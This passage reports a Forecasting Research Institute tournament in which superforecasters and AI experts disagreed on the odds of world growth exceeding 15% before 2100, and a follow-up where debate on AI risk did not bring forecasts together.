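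More argument may not bring the two groups together. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters, who have strong prediction records, and 80 AI experts how likely world growth was to exceed 15% in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster initially said 5% and the median expert 25%. After the groups exchanged arguments, with rewards for understanding each other, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed at 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours considering the other side's arguments about AI risk, and their forecasts didn't converge either. According to Asterisk, this is because the arguments are weak evidence, so people reasonably stay close to their initial beliefs.
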